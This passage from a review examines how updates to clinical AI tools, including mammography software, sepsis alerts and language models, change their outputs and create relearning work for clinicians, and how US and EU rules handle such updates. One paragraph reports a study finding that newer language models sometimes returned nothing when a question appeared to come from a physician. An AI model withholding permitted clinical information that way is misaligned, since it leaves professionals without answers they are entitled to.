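Larsen and colleagues give enough counts to calculate a compatibility score for the cancers, though they don't calculate it themselves. This score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the table, a cancer that the model scored 10 counts as correctly flagged.

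| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions gave a 10 | 631 | 66 |
| Only version 1.7 gave a 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Only version 2.1 gave a 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Neither version gave a 10 | 37 | 87 |
| Total with a 10, version 1.7 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 90 of 200 (45.0%) |
| Total with a 10, version 2.1 | 689 of 737 (93.5%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Compatibility score | 631 ÷ 642 = 98.3% | 66 ÷ 90 = 73.3% |

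After the update, 47 of the 200 interval cancers had gained or lost a flag, but the totals for interval cancers do not show this. The compatibility score for all cancers pooled, 95.2%, also hides the problem.

Radiologists had found the screen-detected cancers without AI, so the update was most compatible with the old version where they needed the least help. Of the 24 interval cancers that lost their flag, both radiologists had rated 20 as negative, so the old version's score of 10 would have been the only warning for those women.

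Some of those warnings may have been due to chance. About a tenth of all examinations score 10, so roughly 20 of the 200 interval cancers would have done so even if the software had detected nothing. Larsen and colleagues didn't check which part of the image the software had marked. Kelly and colleagues, who checked this for Google's system, found that it marked the exact spot in only 58% of the future interval cancers it flagged. Many of the changes were also small. Of the 23 interval cancers that gained a 10, 19 had already scored 8 or 9, so a different threshold could raise or lower the compatibility score.

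A few changes were large. Sixteen screen-detected cancers went from the low-risk range of 1 to 7 with the old version to a score of 10 with the new one. One of them, a four-millimetre tumour in a 53-year-old woman, had scored 5 with the old version.

The invasive screen-detected cancers that scored 10 only with the new version were smaller than those that both versions flagged, with a median diameter of 9 mm against 13 mm. About a quarter showed up as an asymmetry between the breasts, compared with a sixth of those flagged by both. Larsen and colleagues see no obvious explanation for the improvement, though a radiologist might reasonably infer from these differences that version 2.1 is better at small cancers and asymmetries. They were also surprised that any screen-detected cancer scored lower after an update. In three of the 11 that lost their flag, both radiologists had rated the suspicion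 of cancer as at least intermediate. This is an example of update opacity in an ordinary product, and it persisted even though the researchers had every woman's diagnosis and both versions' scores.

### What a score of 10 means after the update

On average, a score of 10 meant almost the same with both versions. Of the examinations that scored 10, 5.4% had a screen-detected cancer with version 1.7 and 5.5% with version 2.1. The new version gave a 10 to about 7% more of these cancers, but also to about 5% more examinations overall, so the proportion barely changed. A radiologist who had learned that about one in 18 examinations scoring 10 has a cancer could still rely on that figure.

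A radiologist interprets a 10 alongside what she sees on the mammogram. The original radiologists had recalled 3,071 women for further tests who turned out not to have cancer. Version 1.7 gave 774 of them a 10, and version 2.1 gave 963. Among all the women recalled, the share of 10s that were cancers therefore fell from 45% to 42%. This made a 10 slightly weaker confirmation of a radiologist's suspicion, even though its average meaning had held steady. A score below 10 became more reassuring, since the share of recalled women with such a score who had cancer fell from 4.0% to 2.2%.

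The study doesn't report how many healthy women's scores changed. The number of examinations without cancer that scored 10 rose by about 600, but gains and losses may have offset each other, as they did for interval cancers. If these examinations had lost scores of 10 at the same rate as the interval cancers, about 3,000 would have dropped from 10 and 3,600 would have risen to 10.

No radiologist read these mammograms using either version, so the study can't show whether the update would have changed anyone's decisions. It also covers only one model of Siemens mammography machine. Some screening programmes, however, act on the score before a radiologist interprets it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Under that rule, the update would have added a second reader for 81 of the Norwegian cancers and removed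 one for 35. That is an improvement overall, but it would have happened without any radiologist deciding to trust the software more or less.

### Changes without a new version

Transpara's update raised the share of examinations with a top score by only about half a percentage point. The outputs of Google's mammography system changed more without an update. On older images from five British screening services, the system marked 6.5% of women for recall. When Kelly and colleagues ran the same version at two London services in 2023, it marked more than 11% at each, so they reset the threshold. The two changes are not exactly comparable, because the Norwegian study ran both versions of Transpara on the same images, whereas the women screened in London were not those in the older images.

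The researchers wanted the system's recall rate for women to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. Before they reset its threshold, the system exceeded the first reader's rate by at least seven points at both services. Afterwards, one service just met the target, but the gap at the other was still 5.3 points. They had to set the new threshold using recall rates because the women's eventual diagnoses weren't yet known.

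Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines and a different mix of patients. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, meaning they recalled fewer women without cancer. A radiologist who judges the software by how often it agrees with her may therefore see more disagreement partly because her own practice has changed.

Replacing a mammography machine can immediately change what a score means. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers in Switzerland ran one version of a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms, scoring each from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. For cancers, the median was 28 on Philips machines, compared with 75 and 74 on the other two.

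With a single threshold of 23, the software failed to flag 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machines, but only two on each of the other makes. The best threshold was 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. With these thresholds, a score of 28 would be suspicious on a Philips image but not on a Siemens or GE image. The screening programme's radiologists hadn't known about these differences at first. One of the six sites changed its machine during the study, so a radiologist using the software there would have had to learn a new scale even though the software hadn't changed. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the study had only 130 cancers and no separate set of images for testing the thresholds.

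The scores can also be stable when neither the software nor the machines change. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, who work for Therapixel, followed the company's mammography program at four US centres for up to 20 months. They compared the distribution of its scores, which run from 1 to 10, with a reference distribution for the same software version, image type and make of machine. The correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. When they deliberately used a reference for the wrong make, the correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.83.

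They conclude that the program behaved as expected, although one centre's value fell to 0.923 in its worst month, below the 0.95 they propose as an alarm level. This kind of check also compares only totals, so it would have missed the changes in Transpara's scores for interval cancers, where almost as many cancers gained a score of 10 as lost one.

### One mammography tool through five versions

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a Moscow study, reports tests of five successive versions of the breast-screening application Celsus on a set of 100 examinations, half of them with suspicious findings. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal examinations that the application flagged, and specificity is the share of normal examinations that it did not flag.

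| Version | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The application improved greatly, but not steadily. Version 0.17 had the same overall accuracy as version 0.16, but it caught about four more of the 50 abnormal examinations and wrongly flagged about four more of the normal ones. Version 0.18 had fewer false alarms and more misses than version 0.17. If a radiologist had learned from version 0.17 that a clear result was fairly safe and a flag was often wrong, they would have had to revise both beliefs. Some of the change may come from the threshold, which the testers chose separately for each version.

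Each of these examinations accounts for two percentage points of sensitivity or specificity, so small differences may not hold for Moscow's patients in general. The developer also received a report after each round of testing, so later versions may fit these 100 cases unusually well. The study gives only overall results, so readers can't calculate how many correct answers each version lost.

Some updates expanded what the application looked for. Version 0.16 began to report fibrocystic changes (benign lumps and cysts), and version 0.17 began to report skin thickening and inverted nipples. Until an update added one of these findings, radiologists could not take its absence from the output to mean that the application had looked for it and found none. The two versions reached clinics about six months apart, and version 0.18 followed within another eight months.

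The researchers also had an expert score a sample of outputs from routine use each month. The scores dipped in months 15 and 16, which the researchers attribute to a change of expert in month 15. But version 0.17 also arrived that month, so the new expert, the new version or both could have caused the dip.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis models give alerts throughout a hospital stay, so a change in their behaviour can quickly alter a nurse's working day. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, during a wider rise in alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. Over about six weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the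 hospitals had a third fewer patients.

The researchers didn't measure how many alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. A nurse could easily notice that there were more alerts, but couldn't easily tell whether each one had become less meaningful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the first version at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. The new version uses a different statistical method, and each health system had tuned it to its own past patients. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one.

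With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. An alert was therefore nearly twice as likely to be right, and a nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts would now give the new ones too little weight. But scepticism was still reasonable, because even at the health system with the most accurate new alerts, 74% of flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

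Clinicians need to reinterpret the scores, even though both versions use a scale from 0 to 100. In the COVID-19 study, a score of 6 counted as an alert. With the new version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If hospitals used these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three.

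Epic advises disregarding the new version's scores in the first hour of a patient's stay if there is no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during this period, so the lack of an alert in that hour shouldn't reassure a doctor.

After the switch, the old version kept producing scores in the background. Wong and colleagues use these scores to compare the versions' average performance, but don't report how many patients the old version correctly flagged and the new one missed. The hospitals could work this out from the two sets of scores.

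Clinicians who change jobs may encounter either version. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

The new version can also be stable once installed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. They kept the model unchanged from March to August 2024, hid its scores from clinicians and measured its accuracy every week. They found no drift over 198,494 hospital visits. This is good evidence of stability, but it covers less than six months, and the weekly accuracy measures might not reveal a change in the number of alerts. The London system's recall rate, for example, nearly doubled while its area under the curve held steady.

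Hospitals can change what clinicians see without changing the model. Many mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, to limit alert fatigue. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with data from three other hospitals in the Boston area. They checked each score against whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. An early false alarm could silence a later alert that would have been right. With muting on, the absence of an alert no longer means that the patient's score is low, because the patient may have had an alert earlier in the day.

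### Language models and random variation

Comparing two versions of a mammography model is relatively simple, because an unchanged model should give the same image the same score every time. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same version can give different answers to the same question. A single answer from each version therefore can't show whether the update caused any difference between them.

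*Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* gives an idea of how much answers vary by chance. Researchers ran one model three times on the same knee-replacement cases. Its overall performance was similar each time, but any two runs differed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications. If a new version had differed from the old one on 16 classifications, that would not have been evidence of a change.

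Researchers can separate the effect of an update from the variation between runs by asking each version the same question many times. If a model recommends a scan in 80% of runs, two runs of that version will disagree 32% of the time. If the new version also recommends the scan in 80% of runs, answers from the old and new versions will disagree just as often. If the new version recommends it in only 20% of runs, they will disagree 68% of the time, and the update accounts for the extra 36 percentage points.

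*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested a series of OpenAI models on 45 cases, putting each case to each model ten times. The older gpt-3.5-turbo got 22 cases wrong every time, while the newer o4-mini-high did so on only four. But the number of cases with both right and wrong answers rose from five to 20, so the number that were always right rose only from 18 to 21. The newer model gave good advice much more often, but its advice on the same case was less consistent. Another newer model, gpt-4.5-preview, was either always right or always wrong on each case.

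If researchers put each question to a model only once, they can't determine later how much its answers varied at the time. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* tested each model once on each case, in February 2026. The researchers decided against repeating the test months later because the companies might have changed the models by then without documenting it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends specifying a locked version, running each case repeatedly and comparing models on the same cases.

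*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) follows much of this advice. Its researchers put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times for each combination of version and access route. They included the access route because ChatGPT and a direct connection to the same model can differ in their hidden instructions, tools and safeguards. A clinician who switches between them could therefore get different answers from the same version.

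The thyroid comparison, in which chatbots changed four to seven of their 12 answers over 11 months, is harder to interpret. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* attributes the variation to randomness and changes in training data, but the counts don't show how much each contributed. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and some were further away. Only some of the chatbots had incorporated guidelines published in 2023.

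How closely two versions agree also depends on the task. *Evaluation of large language models in percutaneous coronary intervention decision-making* tested models on decisions about opening narrowed heart arteries. Results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.86 on one group of three tasks and 0.96 on another. The paper reports that models repeated their answers reliably on the second group, so randomness may explain part of the lower correlation on the first.

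Outside medicine, a new version can change outputs far more than chance or wording does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 scientific papers. With instructions to accept about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. All 19 papers whose verdict changed went from acceptance to rejection. Changing the instructions or software moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the two versions always differed by at least 43. A user could soon learn that the new version is stricter, but changes in both directions, as with Transpara and the interval cancers, are harder to learn. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which questions a new language model will get wrong that the previous version got right.

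The way users have learned to ask questions can go out of date too. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important clinical information, includes a comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o did worse when the question seemed to come from a layperson. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse when it seemed to come from a physician, because they sometimes returned nothing. A doctor who had learned to state her profession to get a fuller answer would have been better off leaving it out with the newer models. The researchers warn that the comparison is too small to be reliable, and they ran GPT-4o only once on each of 22 cases.

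Clinicians reading published evidence about a language model may not be able to tell which version it describes. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, makes this criticism of a review of language models in mental health care, which covered studies from November 2022 to March 2026. During that time, "GPT-4" referred to several releases that behaved differently. Accuracy on one test of identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 releases. If a review pools results under the shared name, its average may not describe any version a clinician can use.

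## The cost in clinicians' time and expertise

Few studies of clinicians working with AI focus on time. Strong and colleagues found that time or efficiency was the main outcome in only nine of the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable results. Studies that measure time show roughly how long clinicians take to use and check a tool, but the extra time an update requires has to be estimated indirectly.

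### Time saved and time spent checking

In the AI group of the MASAI trial, only mammograms that scored 10 got a second reader, while every mammogram in the comparison group had two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 61,248 readings for 53,043 women with AI and 109,692 for 52,872 women without it, a reduction of 44.2%. Radiologists using AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

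The trial counted readings but not how long they took, and some take much longer than others. In a German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. When the AI raised a "safety net" alert, prompting them to look again at a suspicious examination, the median was 99 seconds. The researchers couldn't time the group working without AI, so some of the difference may be because the examinations tagged as normal were easier to read anyway.

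Other studies timed readers with and without AI. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes one such study of 18,680 chest X-rays. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* timed radiologists looking for bulges in the brain's arteries, and *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* timed doctors reviewing video from a swallowed camera.

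| What clinicians read | Mean time without AI | Mean time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, normal according to the AI | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Chest X-rays with findings | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
| Brain artery scans | 179.4 seconds | 136.0 seconds |
| Capsule endoscopy videos | 17.9 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

Across all the chest X-rays, AI saved 1.5 seconds per image. The radiologists interviewed in Thailand read an average of 31 X-rays a day, so it would save them about 47 seconds a day. One extra minute of checking after an update would take more time than AI saves in a day.

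False alarms don't always take much time. The capsule endoscopy software drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them marked nothing that the researchers could confirm as a lesion, yet doctors still finished faster with it. They could presumably dismiss most of the boxes at a glance. In other work, false alarms take longer to rule out. A radiologist, for example, can't safely dismiss a possible brain bleed without looking at the scan. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, using software that flags bleeding in the brain. About a third (22) agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the system's benefits, though the survey didn't measure that time.

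Clinicians can dismiss a false alarm quickly partly because they have seen many like it. If an update replaces familiar false alarms with the same number of unfamiliar ones, clinicians could therefore spend longer dismissing them, though none of these studies tested this.

### How the saving depends on the threshold

In MASAI, 3,800 examinations (7.2%) scored 10 and so got a second reader. If a fifth had needed one, and nothing else had changed, the number of readings would have fallen by about 38% instead of 44%. The share of Norwegian examinations that scored 10 was about half a percentage point higher with the newer version of the same software. A rise of that size in MASAI would have made the reduction only about a quarter of a percentage point smaller, so an update can leave the number of readings almost unchanged even if radiologists need time to get used to it.

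The threshold mattered more in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a Swiss study of three makes of mammography machine. The software flagged 18.6% of mammograms with a single threshold for all machines and 12.7% with a separate threshold for each make. Even the lower figure is twice the 6.3% that the programme's radiologists had sent to a consensus conference, where doctors discuss doubtful cases. If every flagged mammogram had been discussed, the software would have added to the work of these conferences.

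Hospitals could save more of radiologists' time by not having them read some examinations. The German researchers simulated this for the 56.7% of examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Even without these readings, the simulated programme found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI. But radiologists would no longer compare the AI's normal results with their own readings, so they would lose their main chance of noticing that a new version had started to miss cancers.

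### What the timing studies leave out

None of these studies isolates the time clinicians spend because a model has changed. To measure it, researchers could time the same clinicians for some weeks before and after an update, alongside a group whose version stayed the same. They would also have to count time away from the screen, such as training sessions, local tests of the new version and monthly monitoring. The studies above count none of those hours, so a hospital can't tell from their gross savings how much time it would gain overall.

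Hatherley and Sparrow expect maintenance to add administrative work for clinicians, particularly with adaptive models, which need a steady supply of new data. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) includes this point in a broader argument against the cardiologist Eric Topol's prediction that AI would give doctors more time with their patients. The argument is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how long maintenance takes.

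The MASAI results give a hint about how long clinicians take to learn a tool. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists using AI found 20% more cancers than those without it, and over the whole trial they found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to reading with AI and learned to trust it as results came back from the women they had recalled. If so, they were probably still improving with version 1.7 more than a year into the trial. Chance could also explain the increase, and nobody directly tested the radiologists' knowledge of the software.

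### How long relearning takes

A simple calculation shows how slowly one clinician can detect a change. Suppose a radiologist knows that her software raises a false alarm in 10% of healthy patients with a certain kind of scar. After an update the rate is 20%. She decides to check a fixed number of these cases and then judge whether the rate has gone up. She accepts a 5% risk of concluding that it has when it hasn't (a one-sided 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 20% (80% power). The usual approximate formula is:

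n = [1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. If she sees one such case every working day, 69 cases take about 14 working weeks. Among them, she would expect about 7 false alarms at the old rate and 14 at the new one.

The calculation makes several assumptions, most of them generous:

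- She knows the old rate exactly. If she had to estimate it from her own cases, she would need about 157 before the update and 157 after it.
- She learns the right answer for every case and keeps a count. A radiologist who relies on memory would do worse.
- The cases are independent, and the rate changes once and then stays the same.
- She watches only one kind of case. If she watched ten kinds in which nothing had changed, she would have a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one had got worse.

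An exact calculation, without the normal approximation, asks for somewhat more than 69 cases.

Pooling cases across a department shortens the wait. If six radiologists each see one such case a day and record the result in a shared log, they reach 69 cases in 12 working days. Each would have seen only 11 or 12 cases, with one or two false alarms at the old rate and two or three at the new one, so none of them could have detected the change alone. Pooling also reduces the total work, because six radiologists learning separately would need 414 checks. But pooling works only if they all use the same version and threshold, and if differences between their machines don't affect the false alarms.

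If each check takes two minutes, 69 checks take 2 hours and 18 minutes. For a single kind of case, the delay is a bigger problem than the time spent checking, because the radiologist treats patients on the basis of an outdated belief for 14 weeks. The delay is longer for misses, which take longer to discover.

### Losing clinical skill

To work with a model, clinicians need both clinical skill, such as the ability to find a polyp or read an X-ray unaided, and knowledge of the tool. An update can suddenly make their knowledge of the tool obsolete. They may also lose clinical skill by relying on a tool that works well, which would leave them less able to judge unfamiliar outputs after an update.

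The best-known evidence for this kind of loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

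They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

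Critics questioned whether AI had caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. He said doctors may therefore have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the extra caseload, which they attribute mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022. The suspension freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers didn't record.

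The results with AI switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had the software, although this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they had become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. A change in the patients could also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), five researchers in the Netherlands offer a milder reading, which they call "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors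 need when the tool fails, for example through regular practice with the AI off. Such practice would take some of the time that AI saves. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses.

### Later studies of skill loss

In a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

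| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

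Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors in their last phase had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. The two studies' results also conflict less than their conclusions do, because the Norwegian results are compatible with either no loss or a substantial one. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor would find a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end of that interval would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

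Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after hospitals introduced AI, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence on skill loss only in the Polish study and does not count the Norwegian study. Overall, the evidence for a lasting loss of clinical skill is weak, and the evidence against it isn't strong either.

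None of this research concerns doctors who move from one version of a tool to the next. Losing clinical skill and losing knowledge of the tool also call for different remedies. Doctors who have stopped searching carefully need practice without the tool. That practice would do little for doctors whose knowledge of the tool is out of date, except make them better at noticing the new version's mistakes. They need information about the new version or experience with it.

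### Whether better versions reduce the work

The strongest reason to think that updates save clinicians work overall is that they are meant to improve the model, and a better model should need less checking. Clinicians relearn the model once after an update, but fewer false alarms save them time every day. For example, alerts from Epic's second sepsis model were about twice as likely to be correct as alerts from the first, so nurses would investigate roughly half as many patients for each case of sepsis found.

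A new version saves time overall only if it lasts long enough to make up for the time spent relearning it. Suppose it saves 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, as much as AI saved in the study of 18,680 X-rays. A radiologist who reads 31 a day and does all 69 checks herself needs about 36 working weeks to recover the 2 hours and 18 minutes she spent on them. If six radiologists share the checks, each spends 23 minutes and recovers it in about six weeks. Both arrangements therefore save time if releases are yearly, but only sharing does if they are quarterly. These figures cover a single kind of case, so a radiologist who had to relearn several would need longer.

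Clinicians also have to find out that a new version is better before they can safely check its output less. In the teleradiology survey, only two of the 65 respondents said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, so a more accurate version might not change their habits quickly.

Rarer errors are also harder to track. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2%, with the same power and risk of error as before, takes about 790 checked cases instead of 69. At one a day, that is about three years. A doubling from such a low rate affects far fewer patients, and for many kinds of case it would be reasonable not to look for it. But when an error is rare and dangerous, such as a missed bleed in the brain, clinicians can't rely on their own experience to notice that an update has made it more common.

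### Who does the work

Less experienced clinicians often gain the most from AI. In the aneurysm study, AI saved inexperienced readers 64 seconds per scan, compared with 30 for moderately experienced readers and 36 for very experienced ones. The share of aneurysms that inexperienced readers found rose from 69% to 100% with AI. They therefore have the most to lose if an update makes the software worse. They are also less able to notice the decline, because they missed nearly a third of the aneurysms without AI.

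Some of their gain may create work for others. The share of healthy patients whom inexperienced readers correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66% with AI, although that could be due to chance. Each extra false alarm needs a senior colleague or another test to rule it out. In MASAI, AI reduced the first round of reading but not the discussion of difficult cases. There were 2,023 consensus meetings with AI and 1,958 without. If an update produces more puzzling outputs, they will probably end up in these meetings, and a count of first readings would not include the extra work.

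Staff who work at several sites may have to learn more than one set of habits for the same software. In the Swiss study, moving from one threshold to three would have cut flags from 23.5% to 12.9% of mammograms on Siemens machines, but raised them from 5.0% to 8.4% on Philips machines. The programme would have had fewer flags to check overall, but radiologists reading mainly Philips images would have had two thirds more. A radiologist who read images from both would have had to adjust to fewer flags on one and more on the other at the same time.

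Small hospitals are at a disadvantage because they have fewer cases to learn from. Two radiologists who pool their cases would need about seven weeks to reach 69 cases, while six would need less than two and a half. Small hospitals also can't rely on published accuracy alone. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI working alone and found an average area under the curve of 0.89. But they estimated that it could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting, and concluded that each programme still has to test a system locally before using it.

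A local test is much less informative in a small screening service. Suppose a service screens 5,000 women a year and finds 30 cancers, and a new version flags 85% of them. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the service couldn't tell whether the version was excellent or mediocre. A service ten times the size would have a margin of about four points. Both have to organise the test, collect the outcomes and explain the results to staff, but the smaller one has fewer people to do this work.

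## Rules and methods for making updates understandable

A small screening service that can't test a new version properly has to rely on what the maker and the regulator tell it. In the United States and the European Union, the rules on updates to medical AI mainly cover when a maker needs new approval. They do much less to ensure that the radiologist or nurse who uses the model is told about a change.

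### Changes authorised in advance in the United States

In the US, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application for each one.

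The FDA therefore reviews the plan, not every version produced under it. Suppose a maker plans to retrain a chest X-ray model twice a year and release a version only if it detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. Two successive versions could both satisfy the plan by detecting 92%, but miss different patients. Nobody could tell from the plan which patients would be affected.

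Hatherley and Sparrow describe an earlier form of this idea, in which makers of adaptive models would submit an "algorithm change protocol" setting out how a model would change and within what limits. They sympathise with critics who said that the FDA had said little about how anyone would monitor these models in practice, and had even suggested that makers could do it themselves.

A plan can also allow copies of a model to differ. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, makers should specify whether they will install changes automatically or manually, and whether all devices will get the same changes or some will get changes tailored to a site or patient. A doctor who works at two hospitals could therefore use two versions of the same product, both allowed by the plan.

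The FDA relies mainly on labelling, which includes a device's instructions for use, to inform users. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) summarised the recommendations when the FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024. The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users understand that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the maker releases updates, it should revise the labelling to describe the changes, how it made them and how users will learn of them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives release notes and a version history as examples of ways to inform users.

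A maker could do all of this without a nurse on the night shift finding out. She may never open the instructions for use, and her hospital may not forward the release notes. Even if she reads them, a note such as "Retrained on images from additional scanners" could describe what the maker did accurately and completely, but it wouldn't help her work out which outputs to doubt.

### Planned and substantial changes in the European Union

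The EU's AI Act will treat many AI medical devices as high-risk systems, which must pass an assessment before going on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled by the political agreement that EU legislators reached in May 2026. It had been in some doubt because the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another section of the Act's list of regulated products, as reported in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The legislators' amendment moved machinery to that section but left medical devices where they were.

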